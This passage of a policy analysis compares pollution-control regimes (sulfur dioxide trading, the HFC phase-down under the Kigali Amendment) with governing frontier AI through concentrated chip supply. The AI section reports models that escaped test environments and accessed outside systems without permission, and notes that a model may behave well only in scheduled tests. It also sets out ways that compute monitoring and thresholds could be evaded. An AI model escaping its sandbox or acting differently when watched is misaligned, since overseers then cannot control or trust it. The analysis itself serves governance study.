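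Both the programme and railway deregulation kept the cost of these cuts low. Congress had loosened federal control of railway rates in 1976 and 1980, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power stations. Many plants could then cut emissions by changing their coal supplier instead of installing scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from chimney gas. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates that trading cut costs by between 15 and 90 per cent compared with more rigid rules. The range is wide because the savings depend on which rules Congress would otherwise have passed.

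They put the programme's annual cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion and its benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits came from reducing the harm that fine sulfate particles do to people's health, which the programme's designers had barely considered. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected. When Congress passed the law, some studies had estimated that its costs and benefits would be about equal, so the much larger benefits estimated later cannot explain why it passed.

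Regulating sulfur dioxide was politically easier than the number of plants might suggest. Free allowances helped win over electricity companies, which would have fought an auction, and the law encouraged scrubbers partly to protect mines that produced high-sulfur coal. Oye and Maxwell recommend this kind of compensation. The compensation was also affordable, because the entire programme cost less each year than the $11 billion that coal added to the American economy in 2005.

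Measuring sulfur at the chimney works better than taxing it at the mine, because a scrubber can remove the sulfur after the coal leaves the mine. Carbon rules can apply further upstream, since few power plants capture their carbon dioxide. A lack of meters does not explain why Congress still has not limited carbon dioxide, because the 1990 law also required these plants to measure it.

By 2012, the sulfur market had virtually collapsed because of court decisions and the new rules the government wrote in response. The monitors remained in place, and regulators could use them to enforce any later rule.

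### The cases compared

Each duration below runs from the first major restriction to the end of production or use. There was no plan to end sulfur dioxide emissions, so that duration runs from the 1990 law until emissions fell to the national limit.

| | Leaded gasoline | PCBs | Sulfur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Four US additive makers in the 1970s; one worldwide by 2010 | Almost all US output from Monsanto; makers in at least ten countries | None, because it is a by-product |
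| Final sources | About 100 million US cars in the 1970s | Electrical equipment and buildings in at least 114 countries | 263 US generating units at first, then about 3,200 |
| Point of control | Refinery | Factory, then the owner of the equipment | Chimney |
| Years to phase out | 22 in the United States (1974–1996); 47 worldwide (1974–2021) | About 3 for US production (1976–1979); about 20 in most other countries (1973–1993) | 17 to reach the limit (1990–2007) |
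| What remained | Aircraft fuel and lead in soil | More than 10 million tonnes of contaminated material | 5.1 million tons of emissions in 2010 |

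## The HFC phase-down under the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the closest available test of whether the CFC approach works on a greenhouse gas. Chemical companies developed them to replace CFCs and then HCFCs, the milder ozone-depleting gases that many countries used as a stopgap. HFCs don't damage ozone, but many warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Few companies make HFCs, and the Montreal Protocol has limited these gases since 2019.

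### What governments agreed

The treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to add HFCs. The Kigali Amendment cuts HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85 per cent instead of ending them, and measures the gases in carbon dioxide equivalent rather than by their damage to ozone.

| Countries | Baseline | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | Average HFCs in 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | Cuts of 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 and 85% in 2036 |
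| Most developing countries, including China (Group 1) | Average HFCs in 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024, then cuts of 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states (Group 2) | Average HFCs in 2024–2026, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2028, then cuts of 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 and 85% in 2047 |

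Russia and four other former Soviet countries start the phase-down slightly later than the rest of the developed world. India and the Gulf states held out for the latest schedule, India because it expected its use of air conditioning to grow quickly, and the Gulf states because they doubted that the substitutes would work in extreme heat. Each baseline includes an HCFC share, which allows for factories that switch from HCFCs to HFCs before adopting substitutes for those.

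IISD estimates that the amendment could prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Like the larger estimates for CFCs, this one depends on assumptions about how much HFC use would have grown without the amendment.

### Working out China's limit

China's baseline for HFC production is 1,853 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This is its average output in 2020, 2021 and 2022, which was 1,407 million, plus an HCFC share of about 446 million. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a study by the treaty's technical panel, gives output for the three years as 1,212, 1,427 and 1,581 million. China's production may not exceed the baseline from 2024, 1,667 million from 2029, or 371 million from 2045.

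In 2024 China produced 1,530 million tonnes, or 83 per cent of its baseline. (TEAP's text gives 70 per cent, which does not match its own table.) Output could therefore rise by 9 per cent and still meet the 2029 limit. The 2035 limit is the first below the 2024 level. Without the HCFC share in the baseline, China's 2024 production would have exceeded it.

The limit is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the amount of gas it allows depends on which HFCs are used. A tonne of HFC-134a, the common car coolant, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32, which many new air conditioners use, counts as 675. China's 2029 limit would allow either 1.17 million tonnes of HFC-134a or 2.47 million tonnes of HFC-32. A manufacturer can therefore sell more air conditioners under a falling limit by switching to a refrigerant with a lower carbon dioxide equivalent.

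As with CFCs, using recent years as the baseline gave producers a reason to expand before the limits took effect. Chinese output rose by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2022, then fell by 7 per cent the next year. The pandemic probably lowered the 2020 figure somewhat, but companies also knew that their quotas would depend on how much they made from 2020 to 2022. India now has the same incentive, because each extra tonne it makes from 2024 to 2026 adds a third of a tonne to its baseline. Its output grew by 69 per cent between 2021 and 2024.

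### Who makes HFCs

HFC production is more concentrated by country than CFC production was. Only three developing countries report making HFCs, and in 2024 China accounted for almost 96 per cent of their combined output, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. India made most of the rest, and North Korea made a few hundred tonnes of gas a year. American companies could legally produce about 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, less than a sixth of China's actual output. China's share of the world total is probably above 70 per cent. That share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 4,900 or more, compared with at least 2,670 for CFC production by country in 1986.

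In China, a handful of companies hold most of the quotas. The largest, Juhua, belongs to the government of Zhejiang province and has more than a third of them. The others include Sanmei, Dongyue and a subsidiary of the state chemical group Sinochem. In the United States, five companies have production allowances. Honeywell's former refrigerants business and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerants business, hold the largest shares.

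China set its total production quota for 2025 at the full baseline of 1,853 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but TEAP reports that the quotas for 11 HFCs came to 792,000 tonnes of gas, or 1,464 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That is 4 per cent less than China produced in 2024. Prices rose once the quotas began, and Juhua's profit roughly doubled in 2024. Stigler's theory predicts this result, and Juhua benefited without needing a patented substitute.

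### Companies with something else to sell

In the West, the companies that did have patents pushed for controls. Honeywell and DuPont had developed hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down in the air within days or weeks and so cause very little warming. As with DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, HFOs cost several times as much as the gases they were meant to replace, and few customers would switch while HFCs were unrestricted.

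HFC makers took opposing sides in a lawsuit over HFC restrictions. In 2015 the EPA banned some uses of HFCs under an ozone law. Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, two HFC makers with weaker positions in HFOs, sued, and Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the EPA's side. In 2017 an appeals court ruled largely for Mexichem and Arkema, on the grounds that the law covered replacements for ozone-depleting gases and that the EPA could not use it to make companies replace HFCs they were already using. The companies' patents can explain which side each one took. Concentration cannot, because all four made HFCs in the same industry with few competitors.

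Indian companies had the opposite worry, that they would have to pay foreign patent holders for the right to make the substitutes. The Multilateral Fund now lists patents and royalties among the costs it can cover. Equipment makers could also avoid HFOs by using propane, ammonia or carbon dioxide, which nobody can patent as refrigerants. However, propane burns, ammonia is poisonous and carbon dioxide needs high pressure. Some HFOs leave a long-lasting acid in rain and groundwater. Campaigners at the 2026 treaty meeting listed pollution from fluorinated refrigerants among the emerging threats they wanted governments to address, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

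### American and European quotas

Congress responded to the court in December 2020 with a law that cuts American HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, on the same schedule as the amendment. Producers and equipment makers had lobbied for it. Donald Trump signed it less than two months after the United States left the Paris Agreement for the first time. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

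The EPA runs the system much as it ran the one for CFCs, with free allowances for existing companies. Since 2024, total allowances have been 40 per cent below the baseline. The EPA also restricts the use of HFCs in new equipment, and in 2025 it proposed to delay some of those deadlines. Grocers, who would have to buy new refrigeration systems, welcomed the proposal. Some equipment makers, who had already redesigned their products, objected.

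The European Union started earlier, with quotas from 2015, and a 2024 law will end sales of new HFCs by 2050. The quota rules increased the number of companies that regulators had to supervise. Officials reserved part of the quota for newcomers and gave it away free, and well over a thousand companies eventually claimed a share, including many that had little to do with refrigeration. The 2024 law charges €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for quota and requires applicants to have experience in the trade.

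### Ratification and the air

By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported. The 22 that had not ratified it included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, and none of them makes HFCs in significant quantities. They also face little penalty for staying out before 2033, when the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't ratified it begins. The United States remains a member despite leaving the Paris Agreement, and in July 2026 its delegates argued in Bangkok over the size of the Multilateral Fund.

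HFC emissions have not yet fallen in line with the phase-down. The 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer estimated from air samples that the world emitted HFCs equivalent to about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, nearly a fifth more than in 2016. Developing countries had no limits in those years, so the increase is not evidence that the amendment has failed, but it does mean that most of the expected benefit is still to come.

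The gas already in equipment will further delay the fall in emissions. The HFCs and HCFCs in Vietnamese equipment in 2024 could add the equivalent of 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if they all escaped, according to an expert quoted by VietnamPlus. That is more than India's HFC production that year.

### Illegal trade

Europe's HFC quotas fell by about a third in 2018, and the price of some refrigerants rose more than fivefold. Smugglers brought in cheaper gas, mostly Chinese, through neighbouring countries. EIA, the group that investigated illegal CFC-11 in China, compared customs records with companies' reports. It estimated that importers had exceeded the 2018 quotas by HFCs equivalent to about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a sixth of the legal amount. Errors in the records could account for some of that difference.

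American prosecutors brought their first HFC smuggling case in 2024, against a California man who drove cylinders across the border from Mexico under a tarpaulin and sold them online. Having few producers did little to help officials stop the smuggling, as with CFC-12 in the 1990s.

In poorer countries, a refrigerant cylinder may not contain what its label says. Campaigners quoted by KBC said that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants put African technicians at risk. The African countries sent the 2026 Kigali meeting a proposal for better import licensing, and so did Canada, the European Union and others, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). Both groups asked the secretariat for a checklist of what a licensing system needs, and the African countries also asked it to look into free software for customs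 offices.

The treaty's members have become somewhat more willing to punish one another. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first time they had done so to any member, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). North Korea trades very little, so the suspension does not show how they would treat China.

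### A by-product from a few factories

HFC-23 ought to be the easiest of these gases to control because it has only a few specialised uses. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, and per tonne it warms the climate about 14,700 times as much as carbon dioxide. Since 2020 the amendment has required governments to have it destroyed "to the extent practicable".

Only five developing countries report on HFC-23: Argentina, China, India, Mexico and North Korea. Argentina and Mexico each received money from the Multilateral Fund for a single company, at $6.28 and $4.19 a kilogram respectively. These prices equal about 43 and 29 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than 2% of the $25 carbon tax in Metcalf and Weisbach's example. Mexico's reported emissions fell from 128.5 tonnes in 2021 to 380 grams in 2024, and Argentina's from 33 tonnes to zero.

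Air measurements contradict China's reported cut in emissions. Under earlier commitments, emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent worldwide between 2014 and 2017, and China reported a cut of 99 per cent. But scientists analysing air samples from an island off South Korea found that Chinese emissions had risen from about 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 tonnes in 2019, according to Nature's *Scientists call out rogue emissions from China at global ozone summit*. They traced nearly half of the unexpected gas to eastern China, but monitoring stations are too sparse to locate the rest.

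China officially reported HFC-23 emissions of 1,090 tonnes in 2021 and 938 tonnes in 2024. Comparing these figures with the 2019 estimate would exaggerate the gap, because the requirement to destroy the gas took effect after 2019 and factories may have improved since. Later measurements suggest that they improved only a little. In 2024, Adam and colleagues estimated that world emissions had fallen from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still about five times what governments had reported for 2021. A gap of 11,000 tonnes is equivalent to about 160 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than twice India's HFC output. Other industrial processes also release some HFC-23. The researchers thought these explained only a small part of the gap, but warned that their estimate for such sources was very uncertain.

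A few factories can emit far more HFC-23 than expected if their incinerators are sometimes out of order. Suppose a plant makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, along with 1,250 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product. An incinerator that destroys 99 per cent of the HFC-23 leaves 12.5 tonnes. If the incinerator is out of order for a tenth of the year and the operator vents the gas, emissions rise to about 136 tonnes, almost eleven times as much. An inspector who visits on a normal day will find the incinerator running and could learn of the venting only from the company's own records.

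Even China's official figures for HFC-23 differ: the emissions it reported under the treaty don't match those in verification reports for the Fund. TEAP mentions an analysis of the discrepancy, but the Fund's committee ran out of time to discuss it and put it off. India ordered its producers in 2016 to destroy the gas at their own expense and reported no emissions from 2021 to 2024, yet the Fund's plans include $8 million to control HFC-23 there. The money may be for running incinerators, but it is hard to reconcile with India's claim to have solved the problem.

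Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could buy carbon credits from factories that burned HFC-23. Each tonne burned earned 11,700 credits, worth $117,000 at $10 a credit. Destroying a tonne costs Mexico's producer about $4,200 today. By 2007 scientists worried that some factories were making extra gas in order to destroy it. When the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, the factories lost most of their reason to run the incinerators. The Fund's payments are much closer to cost, and Mexico's producer gets most of its money only after someone verifies how much gas it has destroyed.

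HFC-23 is the clearest evidence that a small number of sources does not guarantee honest reporting. A producer has to record the HFC-134a it sells because customers pay for it, but HFC-23 emissions leave no such sales record. The treaty's members took decisions on the gap between reported and measured emissions in 2024 and 2025, and new reports on it were due at the Kigali meeting. IISD describes the gap as one of the more contentious subjects of the 2025 meeting.

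### The 2026 funding deal

Governments met in Kigali again in November 2026, where they settled the Multilateral Fund's $695 million budget for the next three years.

| Period | New money, $ million | Carried over, $ million | Total, including interest, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The new money is the smallest amount for any three-year period since at least 1994, before allowing for inflation, and covers only 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. In the week of the meeting, allAfrica reported that estimate as $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion and attributed it to TEAP. KT Press gave the same range but attributed it to EIA. The estimate is very probably TEAP's, because TEAP's May study had put the need at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion and TEAP (2026) had scheduled an update for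 September. The estimates for later periods in allAfrica's report also roughly match the totals of TEAP's May figures once running costs are included.

Donors disputed the size of the need at the July talks. Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries required. Canada, Japan and the European Union wanted estimates based on countries' actual consumption instead of the most they could consume. China, Indonesia and Türkiye replied that the Fund should match the needs TEAP had identified.

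The donors had a reasonable case. More than a third of the last budget was unspent, and TEAP expected no money to be needed for closing HFC plants before 2030, because China and India were already below their limits. The UN Industrial Development Organization, which runs projects for the Fund, says that some Brazilian refrigeration companies are converting more of their products than it paid for (Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*). It has an interest in making its projects look successful, however, and unspent money can also mean that projects are late. TEAP left out some management costs and deducted money for foreign-owned factories, and it calculated that reversing both choices could raise the total by about 15 per cent. On the other hand, it assumed that every developing country would ratify by 2029, which it admitted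 was optimistic.

The larger costs will come later, when the limits start to cut into production. TEAP assumes that closing Chinese HFC plants will cost $0.86 a kilogram, a figure taken from earlier payments for HCFCs. At that price, buying out all of China's 2024 output would cost about $620 million, most of the Fund's new three-year budget. China will have until 2045 to make its cuts, so the payments could be spread out. But because China makes nearly all of the developing world's HFCs, donors have nobody else to bargain with, and China can ask for a great deal.

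### What the HFC case can isolate

The HFC negotiators could build on an existing treaty and fund, national offices that already licensed refrigerants, and companies that had changed products twice before. Any of these could explain why governments agreed to limit HFCs when they could not agree to limit carbon dioxide, so the agreement alone is weak evidence that having few producers matters.

A better comparison is between HFCs before and after 2016. The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs from 1997, but only in a group with carbon dioxide and other gases, so a developed country could meet its target without cutting them. Few companies made HFCs then too, yet their use kept growing. Small island states first proposed moving HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009, and agreement took seven more years. Having few producers was therefore not enough to bring about a phase-down. The treaty and the available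 substitutes changed at around the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

In 2006 the European Union decided to ban HFC-134a in the air conditioners of new car models starting in 2011, before carmakers had a replacement they were happy with. Honeywell and DuPont presented their HFO for cars soon afterwards. At least in that case, the rule came before the product, and a few companies with large research budgets were able to respond quickly.

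Nitrous oxide allows the reverse comparison, with the same treaty but scattered sources. It both destroys ozone and warms the climate, and Lesotho told the July 2026 talks that it was the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. Lesotho proposed only a scientific and technical assessment, not limits, and withdrew even that, though it may try again. Most human emissions come from farm soils, and farmers have no substitute for nitrogen fertiliser as convenient as a new refrigerant, so the number of sources is not the only difference here either. But the treaty also doesn't limit nitrous oxide from the small number of chemical plants that make ingredients for nylon and fertiliser, where equipment to destroy it is cheap.

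## Frontier AI developers and the supply of computing power

Five companies lead the development of frontier AI, about as many as made CFCs in the United States in the 1980s. They depend on chips from an even smaller group of manufacturers. Some researchers therefore think governments could regulate AI much as they regulated CFCs, by controlling supply near its source. But unlike a gas, an AI model can be copied and spread by anyone who has its files.

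### Counting developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power, or compute, each of the five used in December 2025. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

| Developer | Median estimate, thousand H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
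|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shares is about 2,220, between the values for four and five developers of equal size. The index for the American CFC allowances was about 3,090. The AI figure overstates concentration because it leaves out every developer outside the five, including all the Chinese ones.

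Other counts are higher. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to concentrate on five to ten companies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of frontier organisations in the tens. The count depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still be considered part of the frontier.

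The five probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers' combined 6.1 million would be 38 to 51 per cent of those running. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models or the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

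That share may grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent and expand a third faster than the world as a whole, they will hold 40 per cent in about two and a half years.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Concentration is greater further up the supply chain.

| Level | Leading companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML | All |
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC | 72.5% of revenue |
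| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Large majority of AI compute |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of AI compute |
| Frontier AI development, end of 2025 | The five developers | Probably under half of AI compute |

Epoch AI calculates that the ownership share has risen from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Anthropic also rents a large data centre from a competitor, SpaceXAI.

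The list of chip designers comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the main suppliers. Most of these designers hire another company, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts Samsung a distant second in contract chipmaking with a 5.9 per cent share, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4 per cent. TSMC's share alone contributes more than 5,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. These figures cover all chips, including those in phones and televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production.

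TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company with no commercial rival in machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. An official could keep track of every one of these machines, because ASML sold only 17 in the third quarter of 2026, for an average of about $270 million each, based on the totals in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

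No CFC company ever had a position like ASML's, because a newcomer could start making CFCs fairly easily. Entering advanced lithography would take decades of development and billions of dollars.

### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. By one estimate, there were only about 140 data centres in 2023 of the size used to train GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that year.

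Compute is also excludable, unlike data and algorithms, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a training method once a researcher publishes it, and in the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict a published encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure compute because they can count chips and know how fast each one works. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 32,000 of them running for 90 days would perform about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Several governments have used a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

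The last reason is the small number of suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield proposes using this concentration much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions. Only countries that regulated frontier AI and accepted international checks could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments that wanted the chips a reason to join. The countries that control the chips would have to act together and give up sales to any country that refused.

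He acknowledges that the case for governing compute would be much weaker if developers could train equally capable models with far less of it or spread training across many small sites.

### Checks that a treaty would need

A country would also need to verify that others were keeping their promises. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and rated how close each was to working. The methods a treaty needs most are the least developed, including meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and off-switches built into the hardware. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

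Some simpler tools already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software has also identified AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to hide the training.

Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flags will be mistakes. Inspectors could catch these mistakes by examining each flagged job more closely, but a rival government might not let them.

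A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. Ansari describes an analysis of BLOOM, an older open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. If they had rented computing power from several companies, no single company would have seen the whole run, so the companies would have had to share information about their customers to detect it.

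Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Work that started in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. Requiring such meters is possible because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari thinks this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

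New chips might spread faster than this suggests. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, chips sold before the requirement would make up a ninth of the stock after two years. But today's stock, equivalent to 20 million H100s, could still support about 600 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a government could cheat by keeping its old chips.

### What developers disclose

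Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own reports of compute use, with no independent technical check. The American reporting requirement was part of an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025.

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's high estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity is about two and a half times its low estimate. The CFC producers claimed a far smaller margin of error for their survey.

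AI developers could pool their compute figures through an accounting firm, as the CFC producers did with theirs, but the total would be less useful to a regulator. The same amount of compute can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroys about the same amount of ozone no matter who makes it.

AI has no equivalent of the air samples that revealed illegal CFC-11 production. Inspectors could use power use and heat to find an undeclared data centre, but these cannot show whether its chips are training a model or forecasting the weather.

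Much of what outsiders know about accidents comes from the developers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents too. These reports are valuable, but they don't show how many incidents a company missed or kept quiet, and a developer that reports none may have looked less carefully.

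The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company can see more than a visitor can. A model may behave well in a scheduled test, just as an HFC-23 incinerator may be running on the day an inspector visits. How much embedded evaluators learn will depend on what the company lets them see and whether it lets them publish it.

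### A deal among six companies

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The signatories included all five developers in Epoch AI's count (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and Nvidia, the best-known supplier of their chips.

The two-page accord has four parts. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and will watch for risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It will have an internal team check that these controls work, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again. It will also appoint an independent board committee to make sure that any problems are fixed.

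The six companies' agreement is some evidence that a small group can agree quickly. They form only 15 pairs, and their leaders could all meet in one room. But they promised only to check their own work more thoroughly. They did not promise to build less, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to let in outside evaluators. Members of the Asia-Pacific Partnership also agreed easily when they could set their own goals.

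The accord leaves much for the companies to decide. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it, and two auditors using different tests could reach different verdicts on the same model. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could reduce this problem.

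No Chinese developer signed the "super intelligence" accord. A company that fears losing to a competitor outside the deal has a reason to promise little, as DuPont did when European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Trump encouraged this thinking at the signing when he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

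### Who can punish a developer

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. A company that skipped an audit would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the White House, but it would not face an automatic fine like the one for excess sulfur dioxide emissions.

The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their promises into law later. Some states are already legislating, including Illinois, where SB 315 requires audits of large developers only. This limit spares small companies the expense and leaves officials fewer companies to supervise. However, the law could miss a small company that removes the safeguards from a large developer's published model.

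Governments could make a law easier to enforce by letting a regulator order cloud companies to stop renting chips to any developer that broke it. This would be a serious threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. Google and Meta own their chips, so the regulator would have to act against them directly or block their next purchases.

The main tool across borders is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the controls have not stopped every shipment. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. If all of them were H100s in one place, they could carry out three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. That many chips would still be far too few to close the gap with American companies, which have millions.

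Refusing to sell a product also encourages the buyer to make its own. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the target country's chip industry, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. China has so far found advanced chips much harder to make than CFCs, but it has more reason to try to make them than it had with CFCs.

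### How quickly capability spreads

Controlling chips would give governments lasting power over AI only if advanced models kept needing large numbers of them. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. If that gap holds, a rule covering only the leading closed developers would work for about four months before others could download a similar model.

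The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls as researchers find better methods. How fast it falls is uncertain, so the table shows three possible rates for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column is again based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
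|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 125 |

At the middle rate, the result is 10²⁶ ÷ 6² = 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run that once needed a large data centre would then need about 900 chips. At the fastest rate it would need 125, which a small company could afford to rent. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover any of these three later runs.

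Lowering the threshold would cover them, but also many ordinary projects. Ansari reports that frontier training compute has been doubling about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more of the industry's new models. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it applies to only a few systems. Raising it keeps the number of regulated companies small, but exempts models as capable as those that worried regulators two years earlier.

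Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. They could train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one. They could also modify an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. Start-ups have trained fairly small models across continents, using methods that need little communication between sites. Nobody knows whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers.

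Even so, large developers will probably be the first to reach each new level of capability, because they can combine the best methods with the most chips. Rules for them could give hospitals, banks and software companies some warning of new capabilities. Running millions of copies of a model also takes far more hardware than running one. Sastry and colleagues think controls on compute could still help identify the largest users, even after a model's weights are public.

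### Published weights and CFC banks

Published AI models, like the CFCs left in old refrigerators, stay in use after production stops and are in the hands of people whom a regulator would struggle to find. But a CFC bank can only shrink without new production, while a published model can still be copied.

Running a model does not use it up, and copying one costs very little. If one person downloaded a model and every holder gave a copy to one new person each month, there would be 4,096 copies after a year. Destroying half of them would set the spread back by one month, and closing the company that trained the model would not slow it.

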